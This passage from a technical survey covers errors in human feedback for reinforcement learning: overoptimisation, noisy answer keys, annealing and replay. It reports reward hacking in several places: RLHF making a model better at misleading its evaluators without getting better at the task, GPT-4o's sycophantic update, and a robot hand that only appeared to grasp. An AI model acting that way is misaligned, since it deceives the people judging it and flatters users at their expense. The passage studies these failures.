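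At first, the proxy score and the gold reward both rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the trained policy gives answers with the same probabilities as the starting policy and grows as the two move apart. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

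best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results. α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly the errors reduce the reward later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and is back to 0 at d = 5. The divergence in best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best result in this example comes from about 1,400 answers per prompt. If a developer sampled more, the reward model would score the chosen answers higher, but they would be worse.

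Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they note that it probably fails for very small d.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not help. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its highest gold reward at almost the same divergence.

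In this experiment, every label was correct, because the preferred answer was always the one with the higher gold reward. The gold reward fell only because the proxies generalised badly from these labels. Human error would be an additional problem, and Gao and colleagues name its absence as the main limitation of their work.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

Later work has found the same shape of curve in *direct alignment* methods, which adjust the language model to people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation and may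 have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning resembles that behind the table for best-of-n sampling. Aouad and colleagues' simplified model treats the rewards of all answers as independent and normally distributed, so m comparisons give information about at most 2m different answers. At best, a policy can choose the highest-reward answer among these, and the expected maximum of m normally distributed numbers grows only with the square root of log m. The limit K arises because a policy that has to stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on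 the best answers.

More labels therefore bring diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let the divergence K grow with log M, since optimising less than this wastes information in the labels and optimising more risks overoptimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would support choosing from about ten times as many answers.

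To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so we can't tell from this proxy which is right. For the larger proxies trained on correct labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

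Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. The improvement still followed roughly the same curve, though the fit was slightly worse. But they generated the noise with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes mistakes random and most common when two answers are almost equally good. We can therefore infer little from this result about annotators who consistently prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident. They also used the gold reward to find the best number of answers for each proxy, which a developer who has only human labels can't do.

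### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a reward model affects the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms most developers use to train language models by reinforcement learning. In their simplest case, each answer to a prompt receives a push of

its probability × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

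A positive push tends to make the answer more common and a negative one less common. The term in brackets is the advantage, and COACH treats a trainer's feedback as the same quantity.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless in policy gradient methods. If a bad answer gets the wrong score but the score is still below average, training still makes the answer less probable. If an answer is very improbable, it has almost no effect on training whatever its score. The second kind is harmless only for a limited time, because Shang and colleagues' guarantee requires a lower starting probability for longer training. Best-of-n sampling doesn't offer this protection. An error in one answer out of 1,000 hardly affects the early steps of a policy gradient method, but a developer who samples 1,000 answers will probably encounter it.

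Some errors even help. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre answer 20% of the time, its average reward starts at −0.62.

| Answer | Probability | Push with correct rewards | Push if the mediocre answer wrongly gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
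| Best | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| All others together | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With correct rewards, the push towards the mediocre answer is more than 17 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. The policy's average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best answer is so rare that it gets almost no push. If the mediocre answer wrongly receives −1, only the best answer becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

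Wrongly giving a bad answer a mediocre score is a less obviously harmful error, but it can delay the policy's improvement in the same way, even though the best answer still has the highest score.

The proof assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact calculations, but Shang and colleagues also found the effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half a point for each instruction followed could leave it following only the easier one, while a reward for following both could teach it both. This did not happen with every pair, and in some cases the half points worked better.

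An error rate alone doesn't show how much damage a reward model's errors will do, because that depends on what the policy already tends to do. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better language models. The usual accuracy score, the share of comparisons a reward model gets right, was a poor predictor of language model quality. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

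### When people approve of worse answers

An experiment with a gold reward model can't show what happens when the annotators are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Its trainers approved the apparent grasps, so the error was already in the labels.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. In one task the model answered questions about a long passage, and in the other it attempted programming problems. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check the evaluators as well as the model.

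After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. Training had made the model more convincing and its mistakes harder to find, although the researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model.

A trainer's error rate can therefore rise during training, because the policy moves towards the answers that people misjudge, so a developer needs to measure it more than once. The size of the increase probably depends on the time limit, since evaluators with more time or better tools would presumably catch more mistakes.

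The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become excessively flattering, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that it also endorsed harmful ideas. The brief treats this as an example of sycophancy, in which a model pursues people's approval instead of giving them better answers. OpenAI withdrew the update, which took about 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

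OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company already used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on sycophancy* says that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on these ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI concludes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had previously kept sycophancy in check.

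Several checks failed to stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the case, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the problem. OpenAI also had people try the model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt it was slightly off, but their instructions covered tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. Users liked the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small group of users and compare the results. OpenAI trusted the A/B tests and released the update.

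The A/B tests were a poor check on this error. OpenAI judged the model in them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the ratings will reward flattery in training and then make the flattering model look better in the test. The testers who felt something was off were a more independent source, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

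After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. In the second account, it said that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use would become a more important part of its safety work.

The case shows that approval from a very large number of non-experts can still be misleading. More ratings would not have helped, because the problem was a shared tendency, not random slips. But OpenAI's accounts don't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. The company changed several things at once, called its explanation an "early assessment", and described no test in which it trained the same model without the new signal. Each thumbs-up also may not have been an error. A user may have preferred the flattering answer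 at that moment, and the mistake may have been to treat that preference as a measure of what was good for the user.

### Wrong answer keys

Developers can avoid asking for people's approval when a task has a definite answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the language model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People or other models still have to write the key, so it can contain mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much these mistakes matter.

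In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) describe two earlier papers that found that training tolerates many errors. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using only answers they had classified as incorrect. On MATH-500, a standard test, it scored within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues (2025) randomly reversed up to 40% of the rewards and still reported large improvements.

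Zhu and Kang suspected that many of Shao and colleagues' supposedly incorrect answers were correct. They checked 20 by hand and found that eight were. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and some answers were correct but in a different format. To remove correct answers from the whole dataset, Zhu and Kang used a program for comparing mathematical expressions, two versions of GPT-5 and further checks by hand. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the language model that had judged the answers.

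They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this dataset and on a clean one. The model trained on wrong answers was 9.0% less accurate than the one trained on clean data on MATH-500, 10.0% less on AIME competition problems and 8.5% less on AMC competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

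The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A model can improve by learning the right format even if every answer in the key is wrong, which would explain why earlier researchers saw large gains. Zhu and Kang's model also did slightly better after training when it had a single attempt at each problem. But when it had several attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training, so it had probably not become better at reasoning.

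Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier result to the correct answers in the dataset, but this is probably only part of the reason. If the loss in accuracy grew evenly between 10% and 100% wrong answers, having 16% correct answers would recover only about 1.5% in accuracy. That is less than half of the difference between the 9% loss they found and the 5% loss in the earlier paper.

Zhu and Kang disagree with Lv and colleagues mostly about the kind of error. If a program reverses 40% of rewards at random, correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. But a wrong entry in an answer key penalizes the correct answer every time the model gives it. Zhu and Kang argue that this second kind of error is more realistic, because the programs that check answers are usually deterministic.

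Their wrong answers were also especially harmful because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated them and was therefore already likely to give them. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one. In Shang and colleagues' terms, these errors gave high rewards to bad answers that were already common. Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens the model's existing mistakes and the model generates fewer alternatives.

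By the same theory, a key filled with random numbers should do little harm, because the model would rarely produce those numbers. Yet when Zhu and Kang tried this, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. A possible reason is the algorithm they used, GRPO. It generates a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and calculates each answer's advantage as

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

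A matching answer gets an advantage of 1.7 if four of the 16 answers match the key, and 3.9 if it is the only match. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the theory assumes does not happen. When the key is a random number, GRPO therefore gives a strong push to an answer that matches it by accident.

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions in ordinary language, each with a database query that should answer it. They examined 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 (62%), with two researchers having to agree on each correction. They then trained five language models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the originals were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a test set that other people had corrected.

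This is the most direct evidence that ordinary human mistakes in an answer key can damage a model, though it comes from one small dataset with an unusually high error rate. Changing the algorithm did not solve the problem. When half of the mathematics answers were wrong, five modified algorithms did about as well as plain GRPO, and all of them scored 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained on correct answers. One of the five corrects rewards for a known error rate, but even with the true rate it brought no consistent improvement, probably because it assumes every answer is equally likely to be wrong.

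## Lowering the weight of human reward as training proceeds

A developer who has only human labels has nothing to check them against. If the agent also receives a correct environment reward, its designer can let the trainer guide it at first and then reduce the trainer's influence as training goes on. Researchers call this annealing. In 2010, Knox and Stone required it in their experiments with two sources of reward. The trainer's influence had to shrink with time, or with repeated visits to the same states, because otherwise it could change which policy was best. Behboudian and colleagues later turned to annealing when they couldn't convert advice into a safe form that still sped up learning.

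### The argument for annealing, and where it can fail

Human advice helps most while the agent knows little, even if a fifth of the advice is wrong. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that moves at random takes 20 steps on average to get from cell 1 to the goal. An agent that always follows a trainer who is right 80% of the time takes about six. An agent that already knows the way takes four, so following the same trainer would slow it down. With the goal 20 steps away, the three averages are 420, 33 and 20.

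These figures assume that the trainer's mistakes are random. A trainer who always sends the agent back from cell 3 does the most harm at the start, when the agent has no estimates of its own to outweigh the advice. People also don't necessarily give the most help early in training, when it is most useful. In the study by Thomaz and colleagues, participants gave more rewards per action as training went on.

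While the trainer is helping, the agent's own estimates improve because it keeps receiving a correct environment reward, but only for the states and actions it tries. If the trainer steers it away from part of the task, its estimates there don't improve. And if the agent has never reached the goal by the time the trainer's influence ends, it has learned almost nothing from the environment reward that could replace the trainer's advice.

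The trainer's systematic errors, by contrast, don't shrink at the same rate. A teacher who doesn't know the limits of a robot arm's joints may encourage the same impossible position on the thousandth attempt as on the first. Random slips do average out in a reward model, so the model becomes more accurate as signals accumulate, and annealing then gives less weight to a signal that is improving. Trainers can also learn from what they see, as when a teacher watches the arm jam several times and works out why.

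If all this holds, and the environment reward is also complete, influence should pass from the trainer to the environment reward. In the boat-racing game, a person could punish the boat for circling in the lagoon, and the boat might learn to race. But as the weight of the punishment fell, the boat would go back to circling, because the game's score still favours it. When the trainer knows something the environment reward omits, the designer has to either keep some human influence permanently or add the missing part to the environment reward before the trainer's influence ends.

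### Eight ways to combine the two rewards

Knox and Stone's 2010 experiment used the reward models of two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in the hill-climbing car task. One model produced average driving and the other the best. A new agent then drove for 500 episodes with help from one of these models and received an environment reward of −1 for every step before it reached the top of the hill. It learned with SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the one with the highest estimate.

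The researchers tried eight ways of adding the model's predicted reward Ĥ. The table shows five of them, under the names that later became common. Potential-based shaping adds reward in a way that can't change the best policy. Here, the potential of each state is the highest predicted reward in that state.

| Method | Formula | What it changes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a) replaces R(s, a) | The reward in every update | Falls |
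| Q augmentation | Q(s, a) + c × Ĥ(s, a) replaces Q(s, a) | Action choice and updates | Constant |
| Action biasing | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a) | Action choice only | Falls |
| Control sharing | With probability p, take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) | Action choice only | Falls |
| Potential-based shaping | Add c × (change in potential) to R(s, a) | The reward in every update | Constant |

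The remaining three methods changed the learner before training began, by setting its initial estimates from Ĥ, giving it Ĥ as an extra input, or adding the trainer's preferred action to its list of actions. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode in the methods that lower it. Control sharing started at p = 1, so the reward model determined every action at first.

With both reward models, action biasing earned the most total reward over the 500 episodes, and control sharing came second. With the better model, only these two earned more total reward than an agent that always followed the model. Reward shaping did better than SARSA alone, while the extra input and the extra action did worst. Potential-based shaping had very little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that a trainer's reward shows which action is better in a given state but gives little information about which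 states are better, although the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states are better.

By the last 100 episodes, the weights had fallen to 0.03% of their starting values or less, so the trainer had almost no direct influence. The agents that had received help still did better than SARSA alone in most cases. SARSA did not catch up with most of them even with twice as many episodes. The early help had apparently steered the agents toward experience that gave them better estimates.

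This is weaker evidence for annealing itself. Three of the four best methods overall used a falling weight and none of the worst four did, but the methods also differed in other ways, and Knox and Stone did not test the same method with and without annealing. They also tried several starting weights for each method and reported the best, which a designer with a new task would not know in advance.

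Later work better supports one part of the result. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) found that influencing the agent's choice of action was consistently more effective than changing its updates, which fits their 2012 results. The 2011 version also let the trainer step in at any time while the agent was learning from environment reward. A fixed schedule doesn't suit this, because the trainer may start teaching a new part of the task after the weight has fallen. Knox and Stone therefore set the reward model's influence separately for different times, states and actions.

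### Why the entry point matters

Suppose a trainer wrongly gives +3 for every left step in cell 3 of the corridor. With reward shaping, once the learned values settle, a left step in cell 3 is worth 15.8 and turning back in cell 4 is worth 14.2, compared with 10 for entering the goal.

The designer now reduces the trainer's weight to 0. The agent is in cell 3, two steps from the goal, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. With a learning rate of 0.5, it takes 44 steps to reach the goal and wanders as far back as cell 1. Each update removes only a little of the error because it relies on the neighbouring cell's estimate, which is also too high. If the designer lowers the weight gradually, the agent can unlearn some of the error before the weight reaches 0, but it still has to unlearn the rest afterwards.

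With action biasing, the trainer's mistake affects only which action the agent chooses and never enters the table. If the agent has tried each action often enough, its estimates are correct, and it walks to the goal in two steps once the weight reaches 0.

Biasing action choice can still do lasting harm, because the agent gathers little data on the actions it is steered away from. An agent that has hardly ever gone right in cell 3 will have poor estimates for the cells beyond it, so it needs some random steps while the trainer is guiding it. SARSA also separates the bias from the value estimates less completely, because its update uses the action the agent actually takes next. If the trainer's bias leads to a bad choice in cell 3, the estimate for cell 2 reflects that choice until the bias fades and the agent passes through again.

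Knox and Stone found that the choice of data also matters because good advice can make the recommended actions look worse. The agent loses a point for every step in the car task, so all the true values are negative, and an initial estimate of 0 is too high. The agent's estimate for an action falls as it tries the action. If the trainer's model keeps picking good actions early on, their estimates fall first, and the untried bad actions begin to look better. SARSA alone did best when its estimates started at 0, but nearly all the combined methods did better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly the total reward for a good drive up the hill.

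### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied action biasing to agents that use neural networks. Their agent trains two of them separately. The first is a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns action values Q from the environment reward, much as Q-learning does with a table. The second learns to predict the trainer's feedback H, as in TAMER. The networks meet only when the agent chooses an action, which is the one with the highest

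α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. After every step, the program multiplies the human weight α_h by 0.9999, so it approaches 0 and the agent gradually becomes an ordinary DQN agent.

The researchers compared DQN-TAMER with DQN alone, DQN with the feedback added to the reward, and Deep TAMER, which learns only from feedback. On small grids, the agent had to find a goal in an 8-by-8 maze or, in a taxi task, pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The trainers in these tests were all programs that gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 when it didn't. Their feedback sometimes came a step or two late and sometimes not at all, and in some tests it stopped after 30 episodes. Arakawa and colleagues report averages over 30 runs, leaving out the most extreme results.

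DQN-TAMER learned fastest and reached the best results in these comparisons. Adding the feedback to the reward helped when the feedback arrived immediately, but was no better than DQN alone when it was delayed. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare. It also stopped improving when the trainer left, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the environment reward.

The delays were random, but the simulated trainers also had a systematic fault that Arakawa and colleagues do not examine. The trainers measured distance by counting rows and columns and ignored the walls, so they punished the correct step wherever a wall forced a detour. DQN-TAMER's success in a maze with walls is some evidence that annealing can cope with repeated mistakes. Without a count of the cells where the trainer was wrong, however, we can't tell how many mistakes it coped with.

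A real person served as the trainer only in a demonstration with a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera filmed the person's face, and a program counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1. The program reversed the sign about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues report that the robot learned well, but they give no scores and no comparison with another method. If the program misread faces at random, the errors would have averaged out anyway.

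### How fast should the weight fall?

If a program multiplies the human weight by 0.999 after every step, the weight after n steps is 0.999ⁿ of its starting value. It halves when 0.999ⁿ = 0.5, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 steps

A small change in the multiplier makes a large difference.

| Multiplier | Half the starting weight | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 per step | 693 steps | 2,301 steps | 4,603 steps |
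| 0.9999 per step (DQN-TAMER) | 6,931 steps | 23,025 steps | 46,049 steps |
| 0.98 per episode (Knox and Stone) | 34 episodes | 114 episodes | 228 episodes |

When the agent stops following bad advice depends on the true values of its actions as well as on the weight. Suppose the agent in the corridor has the true values and uses action biasing with a starting weight of 1 and a multiplier of 0.999. The trainer's model wrongly predicts +1 for every left step and −1 for every right step, a difference of 2 in favour of going left. The agent goes right as soon as twice the weight falls below the true advantage of going right.

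| Cell | True advantage of going right | Agent goes right when the weight is below | Steps until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 51 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 157 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 262 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 1,009 |

The agent follows the bad advice longest where the choice matters least, which limits the damage. But how long it does so also depends on the scale of the environment reward. If the goal were worth 1 point instead of 10, the agent would follow the bad advice in cell 1 for about 3,310 steps. DQN-TAMER used the same starting weights and multiplier in both of its tasks, although reaching the goal was worth 1 in the maze and a correct delivery was worth 20 in the taxi task. The same feedback therefore probably had much more influence in the maze.

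A schedule that counts steps also doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned. With a multiplier of 0.9999 per step, the trainer's reward keeps 94% of its original weight after an agent finishes 30 episodes in 20 steps each. If an agent takes 1,000 steps per episode instead, the weight falls to 5%, although that agent has made much less progress and probably needs more help.

### Choosing when to hand over

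A designer could instead measure the agent's progress and end the guidance when it stops being useful. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models. The guidance was text from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, rather than reward from a person, so the results are relevant to when to end guidance but not to human error.

During training, another language model checks each answer against the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. The program selects up to five important criteria that the model often misses and adds them to the prompt as hints. It keeps the answers written with hints only if they score higher on the whole rubric than the average answer without hints. The model learns from the kept answers through a separate term in its training objective. After a certain step, the program stops adding hints and continues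 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues chose that step by making a preliminary run and measuring how much higher the model scored with hints than without them. They set the switch near the point where this gap levelled off. They then tried switching at other times with a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions.

| Hints removed at step | Average score on three medical tests |
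|---|---|
| 0 (no hints) | 70.85 |
| 20 | 72.00 |
| 40 | 72.39 |
| 60 (chosen from the preliminary run) | 73.11 |
| 100 | 71.99 |
| Never | 71.06 |

Keeping the hints throughout training removed most of the benefit. On HealthBench, one of the three tests, the model did worse than one trained without hints. The exact step at which the hints were removed mattered less, since removing them anywhere between steps 20 and 100 beat training without hints. But these differences are small, and Hou and colleagues measured the variation in their main results by testing the same trained model three times, not by repeating the training.

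A preliminary run takes a lot of compute and gives a fixed step that may not suit another model. Hou and colleagues also tried an automatic rule, which removes the hints once the average training reward has risen by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a smaller model, the rule did as well as the fixed step on writing (59.50 against 59.44) and better on science (64.54 against 63.10). Most of the gain in science came from a test on which the same model's scores varied by several points between evaluations.

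Hou and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method, RuscaRL, which trains on answers written with and without hints under the same objective. When RuscaRL removed most of its hints after about 100 steps, the reward dropped abruptly and never fully recovered. This resembles the difference between reward shaping and action biasing, but only loosely, because the hints in RISE-RL also change the model's parameters directly.

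A progress rule of this kind needs a trustworthy measure of progress, which a correct environment reward provides. If the designer instead measured progress by the trainer's approval, a trainer who approved of bad behaviour would end the guidance too early and leave the mistake in place.

### When the trainer leaves and a model stays

In practice, the hand-over often happens because the trainer has had enough. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, planned for this. Fifty people with no previous knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm each guided agents in a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. They moved the mouse over a window to show how well the agent was doing, which gave a continuous stream of values instead of occasional clicks. The program added each value to the environment reward:

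reward = human feedback + environment reward

While a person gave an agent feedback, a neural network learned to predict that feedback. After ten minutes, the person stopped and the network supplied the feedback for another ten. Zhang and colleagues report that ten minutes of human feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with an agent trained without it.

GUIDE replaces the trainer with a network but does not reduce the weight of the feedback. Its designers wanted the network to match the person's feedback closely, so that the agent's reward would change as little as possible when the person left. If it matches well, the network also repeats the person's systematic errors, and no one is there to correct them. Because the feedback is part of the reward, these errors continue to affect the agent's values.

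In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found another problem in the data from the same 50 people, who gave very different feedback to nearly identical behaviour at different times. In the treasure task, for example, a trainer may praise exploring at first and later expect the agent to go straight to the treasure. If the trainer gives exploring +0.8 early on and −0.4 later, a network fitted to both values will predict about +0.2, which was never the trainer's opinion.

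Ji and Chen compare only feedback that a person gave within the same window of about five seconds. Each window contains ten short clips of behaviour, which make 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher feedback counts as the preferred one, but a difference of less than 5% of the feedback range counts as a tie. The program then fits a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the trainer's standard changes slowly, it is almost the same for both clips in a pair, so the change has little effect on the comparison.

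In a second version, the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair, and the program trains a new reward model on the average of their votes. Agents in the two maze tasks trained with real feedback for ten minutes and then with a reward model for another 50 minutes.

| Feedback from | One person's model | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 people with the best cognitive test scores | Better than GUIDE in all three tasks | Best in all three tasks |
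| All 50 people | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure task | Best in all three tasks |

In the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks, voting did better than a detailed reward that experts programmed. This result is good evidence that removing drift and individual quirks makes a stand-in more useful, but it doesn't address mistakes that a person makes in every window or that most of the 50 people share.

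In the maze tasks, the agent therefore spent five-sixths of its training following a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The main tests Ji and Chen report vary how the reward model learns, not its weight. Because the tasks also have an environment reward, a natural test would be to lower the reward model's weight over those 50 minutes.

### Brain signals and a heavier human weight

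One recent experiment points in the opposite direction. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used electrical signals that the brain produces when a person notices an error. A program used these signals to estimate the probability p that the person had seen a mistake. The human reward was 1 − p, and it supplemented an environment reward for completing the task and avoiding collisions.

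The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without touching the objects in between. In the last third of training, agents with only the environment reward never succeeded. Agents with the brain signals succeeded 39% of the time, and agents with a detailed programmed reward 54%. Kim and colleagues also compared fixed human weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and agents learned fastest and performed best at the end with 0.7. They suggest starting with a low weight, so that the agent explores, and raising it as training proceeds. They didn't test a changing weight, and they call these observations "not definitive".

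The argument for annealing doesn't apply to this experiment. After 150,000 steps, the agents trained only on the environment reward had learned almost nothing useful, so it was too early to shift weight from the human reward to the environment reward. Kim and colleagues also scored the agents partly on how closely they followed an expert-defined path, and the environment reward did not cover this. The human signal could therefore supply information that the agent needed until the end of training.

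The signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier study, so they can't show how people would react to the arm as it improved. The program classified most people's signals correctly 70% to 90% of the time, and any misconceptions those people might have had about the new task couldn't affect the result. The experiment therefore shows that a heavy weight can work with a noisy signal, but it doesn't test what happens when a trainer is consistently wrong. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

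## Removing human data from the agent's memory

An annealing schedule lowers the influence of the trainer's signal, but many agents also store past experience and keep learning from it. If the stored experience contains a mistake, the agent may learn from that mistake again long after the trainer has left. A designer can therefore also reduce the share of human data in the agent's training examples, which some researchers call forgetting.

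### Replay memory

In the corridor, the Q-learning agent used each step for one update and then discarded it. An agent with a neural network usually saves each step in a replay memory, also called a replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. At each update, the program draws a random batch of records, often 32, and trains the network on them. The network can learn from the same experience many times, and a random batch is more varied than the agent's last 32 steps. Once the memory is full, which may take a million steps, new records overwrite the oldest.

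Suppose the agent in the corridor receives the trainer's signals on top of the environment reward, and the trainer accidentally gives +6 for one left step in cell 3. The agent corrected this mistake after two more left steps when it had no memory. With a memory, it keeps learning from the record of +6, and its estimate settles near the average over all stored left steps from cell 3. A left step there is really worth 1.71 less than a right step, so left looks better as long as wrong records make up more than 1.71 / 6 = 28.5% of those stored steps. The agent needs three unrewarded left steps to outweigh one mistake, and 26 to outweigh ten.

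Most research on removing human data concerns recorded demonstrations, where a mistake is a poor choice of action. The recorded reward usually comes from the environment, so it is correct, and the agent can learn from it that the action was poor. When a trainer gives a wrong reward, the error is in the reward itself, and nothing else in the record contradicts it.

Results about demonstrations therefore apply only partly to human reward. In both cases, the share of human data in each batch determines how often the agent relearns a mistake. But a method that uses correct rewards to detect poor demonstrations can't detect wrong rewards in the same way. A designer can, however, delete a trainer's reward and keep the rest of the record, which still correctly shows where the action led.

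### How much human data goes into each batch

DQfD, the method in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), keeps human and agent data in one memory. It first trains the network on demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. The agent then starts to act and adds its own steps to the memory. New steps eventually overwrite the agent's older ones, but never the demonstrations.

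DQfD has no fixed human share. It draws records in proportion to

(size of the last prediction error + bonus)^0.4

The bonus is 1 for a demonstration and 0.001 for the agent's own step. The program therefore draws a demonstration about 1.3 times as often as an agent's step if the network's prediction was off by 1 on both, and about 16 times as often if the network already predicts both perfectly. It partly compensates by making smaller updates for records it draws often, but demonstrations never drop out of training.

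A simpler method keeps human and agent data in separate memories and draws a fixed proportion of each batch from each. Human Experience Replay, an earlier method for Atari games, took 16 of the 32 records in each batch from more than five hours of human play. R2D3, a later method, also used a fixed proportion and worked best in its experiments when the human share was small.

Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, reduce the human share to zero. Their method, ForgER, also uses two memories. In episode k, it calculates

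forgetting rate = min(1, k / d)

where d is the episode in which the human data runs out. The forgetting rate is the agent's share of the batch, and the rest is human data. With d = 50 and a batch of 32, the numbers are:

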